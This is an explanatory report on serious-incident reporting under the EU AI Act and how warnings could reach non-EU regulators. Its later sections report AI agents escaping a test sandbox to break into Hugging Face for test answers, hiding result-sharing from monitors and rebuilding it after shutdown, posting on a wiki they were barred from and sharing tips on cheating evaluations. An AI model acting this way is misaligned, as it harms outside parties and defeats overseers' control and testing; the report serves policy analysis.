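# The EU AI Office and Other Regional Regulators in Global AI Incident Notification

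## The EU AI Office and the path an incident report takes

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Office works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Office. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

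But companies sell the same models across much of the world. A fault that wrecks a waterworks in Portugal may wreck another in Chile the next day, and the Chilean government has no right to see the report the developer sent to the EU AI Office. No treaty obliges states to notify each other of AI incidents, so Chile would get a warning only if someone chose to send it and the law allowed them to. For nuclear accidents, governments agreed the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident after Chernobyl, which requires a state to warn any other state the radiation may reach.

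### A department of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no legal personality of its own, unlike an independent agency such as the European Medicines Agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put it inside the Commission's department for digital policy, under that department's annual management plan and with officials redeployed from its staff. Under the AI Act, references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a copy of the law with the definitions built in. So a report that reaches the Office has reached the Commission, which would also be the sender of any warning from the Office to a foreign government.

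Under Article 7 of the 2024 decision, the Office contributes to the Commission's cooperation with non-member states and international organisations by promoting the Union's approach to AI, taking part in cooperation on regulation and governance, and helping to carry out international agreements. The article does not mention incident warnings. They could fall under "governance", but the decision does not suggest that warning foreign governments is one of the Office's regular jobs. The decision also leaves the Union's diplomatic service in charge of its own functions in foreign and security policy, which could matter if an incident looked like an attack by a state.

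The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a sentence to the Act that entitles the Office to "adequate resources". It also gave the Office sole charge of many AI systems built on general-purpose models, and with them a second stream of incident reports.

### Systemic-risk models and their providers

The duty to report incidents to the Office applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), which excludes most general-purpose models. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the chain of products that depend on a model.

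Under Article 51, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model falls into the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks. A model also falls into the class if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one addition, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ of these a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general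 purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a company may challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite its size.

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the finished model, but it is crude because a cleverly trained small model can match a larger one. The European Commission's power to designate models covers that gap, because its criteria include capability evaluation results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. A government outside the Union can therefore find out which models fall under the duty, even though it cannot read the reports about them.

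The duty falls on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The law applies to any provider that makes its model available in the Union, wherever it has its headquarters, so it mostly governs American and Chinese firms, which train most of the models at this scale. A provider based outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) explains. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a company that adjusts somebody else's model for its own purposes as the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases.

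### Reports, alerts and databases

An incident report is the detailed document a provider sends to a regulator. It may describe how the model failed, who was harmed, and which safeguard an attacker bypassed, so it can contain both trade secrets and instructions for repeating the attack. Article 55(3) applies the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, to everything the authorities obtain this way.

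An alert is much shorter. One authority sends it to others so that they can act: find out who in their country uses the product, restrict it, tell operators what to watch for. For that they need the name of the product, the kind of failure and a recommended precaution. They can usually do without the company's logs. (The Act has its own use of the word, which is easy to trip over. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risky model, but that message travels towards the Office and never leaves the Union's own institutions.)

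A public incident database serves researchers, journalists and policymakers looking for patterns. The best-known official example is the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which gathers cases from news coverage. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission said it was seeking alignment with that monitor and with the OECD's common reporting framework. Shared categories would make incidents easier to compare, but the monitor would still miss confidential cases, because an incident known only to the provider gets no news coverage. The Act does create an EU database for high-risk AI systems, but companies use it to register their products rather than to report incidents.

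The wording of official documents adds to the confusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system". It would warn market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale in the Union. A report may well work as a warning for them, but it does not warn a regulator in Chile until somebody turns it into an alert and sends it.

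### Article 55 and Article 73

The Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, and commentary often runs them together.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". National authorities receive the information only "as appropriate". The article sets no deadline in days. Specific deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure.

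Article 73 covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of such a system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. That authority must then notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action itself.

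The two duties also differ in that Article 73 ties a report to a member state where the incident occurred, whereas Article 55(1)(c) doesn't mention location. This makes Article 55(1)(c) the more promising starting point for warnings that need to be sent across the EU's border.

Suppose a Californian company sells a systemic-risk model, and a Portuguese firm uses it to build software that keeps water pumps within a safe pressure. The software fails and the pumps burst. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Portuguese firm has to report to the Portuguese authority under Article 73. If its model played a part, the Californian company has to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The two reports may describe the failure quite differently, since each company knows a different part of the system.

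Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the model it is built on. The new Article 75(1a) requires the provider to send its high-risk incident reports to the Office instead of a national authority. The same applies to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure, so a report on the water-pump software would still go to Portugal even if the Californian company had built all of it. When a report does go to the Office, the Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. For an American company with a representative in Dublin, that is Ireland, even if the harm occurred in Spain. This is a strange choice for a warning system, and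 it suggests that the drafters were thinking more about supervising the company than about protecting other people from similar harm.

The Commission's draft guidance and reporting form cover only high-risk systems. Systemic-risk models have their own reporting template, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 26 September.

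### When the duties apply

The Act applies in stages, and in 2026 the legislators postponed part of it. The main dates for incident reporting come from the amended *Article 113* and a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models that reach the market from this day on, including incident reporting under Article 55; the confidentiality rule, Article 78 |
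| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to investigate providers of models and to fine them; the Act's general date of application, which covers Article 73 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements for high-risk AI in products that other Union safety law already regulates |

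For the first year that the duty to report on models was law, the Office received information from providers and discussed compliance with them, but it could not punish a company that failed to report. It has had that power since August 2026. The grace period for older models probably matters less than it seems to, because the leading companies replace their models often.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, although summaries of the amendment tend to describe the high-risk rules as postponed. However, the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. The most natural reading is that providers have had a duty to report on high-risk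 systems since August 2026 but will have no such systems to report on until December 2027. The amending regulation does not address the point. For now, Article 55 is the reporting duty that has practical effect.

### From detection to a foreign authority

An incident like the burst pumps in Portugal has to go through six stages before it leads to a useful warning in Chile: detection, reporting, intake and assessment, a confidentiality check, onward sharing, and receipt abroad. The process can stop at any stage.

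Detecting an incident is harder with a model than with a pump. The utility sees the damage first, and the firm that built the software may see it next. The Californian company may not hear of it until days later, if at all, and then has to work out whether its model contributed. The second stage begins only after that, with the company's report to the AI Office.

When the Office receives a report, it has to judge whether the incident was a one-off installation error or a flaw that will appear wherever the model controls machinery. That judgment determines whether other countries have reason to care. Officials may need more information from the provider to make it, and although the provider is usually the best source, it also usually has the most to lose from the finding.

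If the flaw looks general, someone must then check the report for confidentiality, separating what the Office may share, and with whom, from what it must withhold. The reporting rule names only the AI Office and the member states' competent authorities as recipients, so any information Chile receives comes through a decision under Article 78.

Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission, and Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform a member state. Neither these provisions nor Article 55 create a similar duty towards countries outside the Union, or a channel for sharing reports with them. To share a report with such a country, the Office would have to use contacts that exist for some other purpose.

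Someone in Santiago has to receive the message, understand it, and know which waterworks run the software. In a country without an AI regulator, that person could work at a cybersecurity agency, a water regulator or a ministry, and officials in Brussels would have to know which one to call.

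## What providers must report to the AI Office, and by when

A warning to Santiago can be no better than the company report it is based on. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

The clause therefore requires providers to keep track of incidents and document them, as well as report them. Keeping track means collecting evidence while it is still unclear what happened, and documenting means writing it up so that somebody else can check it later. A company that deletes its logs after a month can't use them to work out what its model did two months ago.

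The duty also covers incidents that occur before a model goes on sale. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". In the best-known case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office but did not report two other incidents that became public.

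Article 55 defines neither "undue" delay nor "relevant" information. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts, gives specifics for both. The ninth of its ten commitments deals with serious incidents and has four measures, which cover how to find incidents, what to report, when to report it, and how long to keep the records. Companies that sign the Code of Practice (the Code, from here on) also promise to give this work enough resources for the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement.

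### Finding the incident

If another firm has built a model into a product, the model's developer may see only the requests that reach its own servers. If customers run a downloaded copy on their own machines, the developer may see nothing. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to actively look for incidents.

Providers start with post-market monitoring, which runs from a model's release until its withdrawal. They must also review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. These sources need not come from the EU, so a Californian company could, in principle, learn that something is wrong from a Chilean newspaper story about a flooded pumping station.

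The measure also requires signatories to make it easier for users, and for firms that modify the model or build products on it, to report incidents to the signatory or directly to the authorities. Signatories must do this by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". This is a fairly weak commitment, since a signatory with no such channel has little to tell them. A firm that reports an incident to the signatory must still meet any duty of its own under Article 73.

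The deadlines depend on what the provider knows, so a company that monitors its models closely will learn of incidents sooner and have to report them sooner than a careless one. Because the Code also commits providers to search for incidents, the AI Office at least has grounds to ask a company why it noticed nothing.

### Nine items of information

Measure 9.2 lists what signatories must track, document and report:

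1. when the incident started and ended, or the best estimate of those dates;
2. the harm, and the person or group who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available that shows the model's part in it;
6. what the provider has done in response, or intends to do;
7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do, if anything;
8. an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
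9. any patterns from monitoring that probably have a connection with the incident, such as data on near misses, meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

Only the first seven items have to be in the initial report. Items 2, 4 and 7 contain most of what an official would need to warn another country. The root-cause analysis, which is the part most likely to show an attacker how to repeat the attack, can arrive weeks or months later. An official could therefore draft a warning before receiving the most dangerous details, although a thorough account of the chain of events might also reveal a good deal about the method.

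None of the nine items on the list requires a provider to say in which countries the harm occurred, or where else customers use the same model for the same purpose. A provider might include this information when it describes the victims, but it could leave it out and still cover every item. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, where their recent incidents had affected the Union. If the Commission has to ask about the location of harm within the Union, it will probably also have to ask about harm in other countries, such as Chile.

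Under the Code, signatories report to the best of their knowledge, state which information they don't yet have, and match the level of detail to the severity of the incident. They may redact passages only as far as other Union law requires, which presumably includes redactions to protect personal data.

That last rule could cause trouble for American companies. Samwald and colleagues also allow redactions required by a signatory's national security laws in the separate safety report that accompanies a new model, but Measure 9.2 has no such exception. If the US government classified the details of an attack on an American laboratory, the company might be unable to give the AI Office the information it had promised, and the Code has no provision for resolving that conflict.

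### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory's deadline for its initial report depends on what its model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Consequence | Time for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
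| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, to property or to the environment; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Code counts it as a breach if an intruder takes the weights or if the model itself moves them out of secure storage.

A company has twice as long to report a death as to report a security breach. The most likely explanation is that the drafters ranked incidents by how fast the harm can spread. A failing power grid or a stolen model can hurt many more people within days, and early notice gives the authorities a chance to prevent some of that harm. This ranking is the right one for cross-border warnings.

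Every deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, however long ago the harm occurred. If the Portuguese pumps burst on a Friday and the Californian company learns the following Wednesday that its model was controlling the pressure, its two days end that Friday. The company could meet its deadline without contacting anyone in Brussels, let alone Santiago, for a week after the flood.

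A signatory must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between its model and the harm, so it can't wait for its engineers to finish their investigation. This rule fits a little awkwardly with when the clock starts. A company may know from the first day that its model was running in the pump software, but begin to suspect the model only on the sixth day, when someone has ruled out a faulty valve. On a literal reading, the two-day deadline would have passed before the company had any reason to report. The sensible reading is that the clock starts once the company both knows its model was involved and has reasonable grounds to suspect that it caused the harm.

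The Code also does not specify whose knowledge of a serious incident starts the reporting clock. It puts senior executives in charge of the response, but the first person to recognise an incident may be a support engineer, and in a large company the news can easily take two days to reach an executive. A careful company would count from the time the engineer recognised the incident.

Weekends probably count toward these deadlines, because the Code gives them in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere for sending in documents. The Code makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

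After the initial report, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, correcting earlier information and adding what it has learned since. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may include them in the reports on the earliest one, provided it meets the deadlines for that incident.

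### One breach, day by day

Suppose the Californian company discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. The day of discovery is day 0, even if the theft happened two months earlier.

The AI Office must receive the initial report by day 5. In it, the company names the model, describes what it knows about the theft, and explains what it has done in response, such as changing its access keys. The company also states whether it thinks the authorities should do anything. If nobody yet knows how the intruder got in, the company says so in the report.

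The first update is due four weeks later, by day 33, and the next by day 61. (These dates assume that the company used all five days. If it had filed on day 2, the updates would be due by days 30 and 58.) A third update would be due by day 89, but the company resolves the incident on day 70, so the updates stop. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, by day 130.

The only firm deadline for a complete analysis of the cause is day 130, so the AI Office may wait more than four months for one. The company must add information about the cause to its updates as it becomes available, so the Office should usually learn the main points earlier. A foreign government that wants to protect itself needs a warning based on the day 5 report, even if that report has gaps and errors.

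Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Because nobody can take back stolen weights, the company in the example can close the hole, reassess the danger and treat the incident as resolved while the thief still has the model. It then has to send the Office only a final report, even though the risk to other countries may be only beginning. The Code also sets no limit on how long an incident can stay unresolved. If the company never resolves it, the company has to keep sending updates and the final report never falls due.

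Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep all relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. If the theft happened in March 2027 and an engineer wrote an analysis of it in June, the company must keep that analysis until at least June 2032. This helps when an incident turns out to be part of a pattern. If an authority sees a similar failure in 2030, it can ask the AI Office about the earlier one, and the Office can ask the company.

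### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025, three months after the duty began to apply, the European Commission published a form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the form's fields follow the information required under Commitment 9. Providers can use the form to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued it as a PDF and a Word file and said it would promote consistent reporting.

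Consistency matters more to the people reading the reports than to those writing them. If every company describes the harm in the same place, an official can compare two incidents in minutes and notice that both involve the same model. One useful field seems to be missing. A single incident can produce several reports, so the law firm act legal would have expected a field that identifies each one as initial, intermediate or final. Without it, a reader may have to work out from the text whether a report contains the company's first guess or its settled view. This is a small nuisance for officials in Brussels, who have the whole file, but it would be a bigger problem for a foreign authority that received only one report.

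The Commission also states, as does the Code, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Otherwise, companies would be more tempted to decide that an ambiguous incident wasn't serious enough to report. act legal compares this approach to the data breach rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

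The doubt is reasonable, because the statement doesn't give providers immunity. Article 55 also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models against intruders. A company admits nothing by filing a frank report about stolen weights, but the facts in it may lead the AI Office to ask whether the company's security was good enough.

### What signing the Code changes

act legal describes Commitment 9 as a set of binding obligations. The law firm Paul, Weiss takes the opposite view and says that the Code creates no legally binding obligations. Paul, Weiss is closer to the mark, since the binding duty is in Article 55. Under Article 55(2) providers may rely on such a code to show that they comply, until the EU has a formal technical standard on the subject. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that this one is adequate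 for the purpose, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records.

The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other providers get. Signatories know in advance which deadlines the AI Office will hold them to. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on day 12 has missed a deadline it accepted, and would struggle to argue that it reported without undue delay.

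Meeting the deadline isn't a complete defence. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a company learned within an hour that an attack was spreading between hospitals but waited until the fifth day to report it, the Commission could still find the delay undue, even though the company met the Code's deadline.

Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's running list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Many of the others on the list are small firms that probably have no systemic-risk model and so nothing to report under Article 55. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba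 are not on the list.

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure they all apply the Code the same way. It would be a natural place to settle what "aware" means. The Code also allows for exempting small and medium-sized companies from some of its reporting commitments. That would relieve them of the Code's timetable, but Article 55 has no exception for small firms.

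A provider that has not signed the Code must still track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. If it proposed to report every serious incident within 20 days, for example, the Commission would most likely compare that with the Code's deadlines, which it has already accepted as adequate. But the law itself sets no two-day deadline for critical infrastructure, so if the provider's model brought down a power grid, it and the Commission might first have to argue about what "undue" means. A provider that loses such an argument risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

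## Incidents that the reporting duty may miss

The AI Office can't warn Chile about an incident it doesn't know about. Providers are required to report only serious incidents to the Office, and in 2026 OpenAI's models did several alarming things that may not have met that definition.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines an AI system's failure as a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: to people's lives or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights under Union law, or to property or the environment. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

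The definition covers an incident only if harm has happened, so it excludes near misses. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but the legislators dropped those words.

The Act doesn't explain what makes harm serious. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems gives examples, which are also the best available guide for models because both reporting duties use the same definition. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that a condition that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health. Damage to property counts if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. A disruption of infrastructure is more likely to count if it requires rebuilding physical plant or contaminates water, soil or air.

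The burst pumps in Portugal would probably qualify. If the same fault had only shut off the water for an afternoon, until an engineer restarted the software, the disruption might have been serious but would hardly have been irreversible.

The fundamental-rights category is the odd one out, because the word "serious" is missing from it. Read literally, even a small breach of data protection law would be enough. That makes it the most promising category for a hack that exposes personal data, although most of the reported attacks by runaway AI agents exposed none, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, often using the internet and other software.)

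The definition is about AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A model is the component that does the inferring. It needs other parts, such as a chat window or an internet connection, before it can do anything in the world.

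This matters little for the pump software, where the model is part of a system that failed, but a great deal if a thief copies a model's weights. No system has malfunctioned in that case, and because the owner can still use the original, it's hard to say that property has suffered harm in the sense of the draft guidance. On a strict reading, the theft of even the most capable model would not be a serious incident until somebody used the copy to hurt people.

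### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with limited internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI said that several models took part, including the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

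Accounts of the attack's scale differ. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, while Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* reports 1,200 agents over five days. The attack also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a second company, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

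Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police. On 16 July it published an account of an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, but doesn't say when. OpenAI had also voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information.

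OpenAI had an earlier sign of trouble, which two of its employees described on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Küsters's summary of their talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, agents in separate test runs had been passing results to each other through one of the company's internal systems for about two months. The monitoring meant to catch such exchanges missed this one, and staff found it only because of an unrelated outage. They shut the exchange down, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the activity eventually led to the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI first discovered the exchange, none of the four harms had occurred, so the company had nothing to report under the Act.

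### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German website about programming that had few active users left. OpenAI's agents were allowed to read it but not to write on it. In May and June 2026 they posted about 18,000 messages there anyway, and used the site to exchange tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's evaluations.

The wiki's moderators reacted first, when they began deleting the pages in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that activity stopped abruptly after visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The Nightingale Collective, the independent researchers who investigated the case, took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found out and stopped the agents. Employees told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks before it became public.

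The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. On Monday 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI.

It isn't clear which incident that report covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took it to be the wiki incident, as did Nolan. Regnier's remarks, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), don't make clear which incident it was. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

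Euractiv is probably right. Its article is the latest of the four, and Regnier may have been thinking of the report about Hugging Face, which the Commission certainly had. But journalists in Brussels disagree about whether a report exists, which suggests how little a ministry in Santiago could learn from the outside.

Regnier also would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. The date matters if the report concerned the wiki. If OpenAI's staff found out in June, even the Code's longest deadline of 15 days would have passed by mid-July.

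### Breaches without measurable damage

The intrusion into Hugging Face didn't kill or hospitalize anyone, and it didn't irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it. The intrusion may not count as harm to property either. The draft guidance treats repair costs as relevant, but it seems meant for more lasting damage, and Hugging Face contained the attack and stayed in business.

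However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as Fischer and Presta note. The Code does too, giving signatories five days to report a serious breach.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they aren't binding. A company facing a fine could argue in court that the legislators listed four harms and that a breach is not among them. The Commission could reply that the definition includes indirect harm and that stolen access or stolen weights tend to hurt someone eventually. This reply is weaker before anyone is hurt, because the definition says "leads to" and the breach has not yet led to a listed harm.

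The question is less important for a signatory such as OpenAI, because it has already accepted the five-day deadline. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so its report on Hugging Face was due by 26 July. Meta and Alibaba, which have not signed, could still make the argument in court.

The wiki is a harder case. Nothing was missing from the site afterwards, and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage, so according to The Next Web there is no obvious deadline for reporting the incident. The agents got around a restriction on writing, which is a kind of breach, but a court might not consider unwanted posts on a dormant hobby site serious.

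OpenAI classified the incident as misalignment, which means a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. In mid-September it published its own framework and disclosed several more cases. Euractiv suspects that the company interprets "serious incident" narrowly, since it formally reported only the most serious of its known cases.

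Misbehaviour that does no damage can still be a useful warning. The wiki episode came before the Hugging Face intrusion and was much like it. In both, agents under test found a shared place to exchange tips. If the AI Office had heard about the wiki episode in June, it could have asked OpenAI what else its agents were doing, a few weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The Code currently calls for data on near misses only in the full report on a serious incident, so a near miss unconnected to a serious incident goes unreported.

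BSA, a trade association of software companies, has argued against a broad reporting duty because regulators will have more trouble spotting dangerous cases if companies have to report every small glitch. BSA was commenting on the draft guidance for high-risk systems, but its argument applies equally here. The concern is reasonable because models often behave strangely in tests, and the small AI Office in Brussels could not read thousands of reports about it.

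The 18,000 posts on somebody else's website were more than a small glitch. One workable threshold would be whether a model acted without permission on computers belonging to someone outside the company. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents would both have met this threshold, while ordinary failures inside the laboratory would not.

### Models still in testing

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market, which lets companies and universities experiment without a regulator supervising them.

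Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, thinks the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face intrusion outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, while Article 55 applies to providers whose models are on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release, when the duty does not yet apply. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on scheduled ones.

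The simplest of several replies is that one of the models had been released. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for it under the Act. OpenAI has said that a model it never released was chiefly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol's secondary role may be enough to trigger the reporting duty, since the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes and the Code's deadlines depend on the model's involvement.

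Another reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exception applies to a model that escapes from a closed environment. It fits poorly, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and an escape is an accident. But the exemption itself covers only research, testing and development, and breaking into another company's servers is none of these. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that an experimental agent doesn't enter a legal vacuum when it leaves its test environment.

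The Commission's third argument, which it gave to MLex, is that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would decide case by case. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support, because it exempts companies from the duties for models used for purely internal processes only if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that a case-by-case approach gave companies too little legal certainty.

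The Code appears to cover incidents before a model's release, at least for its signatories. Its ninth commitment applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code counts development before release as part of that lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must also maintain security throughout the lifecycle, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

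A voluntary code can't extend the reach of the law. The reporting duty may also miss accidents with models that never go on sale. If a company shelves a model after an accident, it can argue that the Act's duties never applied because the model never reached the market. The company would then have the weakest duty to report on the models it found too dangerous to release.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude on the legal site Lawfare that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because if OpenAI had been testing only its unreleased model, the simplest reply to Küsters would not apply, and the duty to report would depend on untested arguments about escapes and internal use.

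The Commission may soon have to take a position on accidents in testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during tests. The theory under discussion is that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have already objected that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the Commission wins that argument, providers will find it much harder to treat an accident in testing as a purely internal matter.

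### Harm outside the Union

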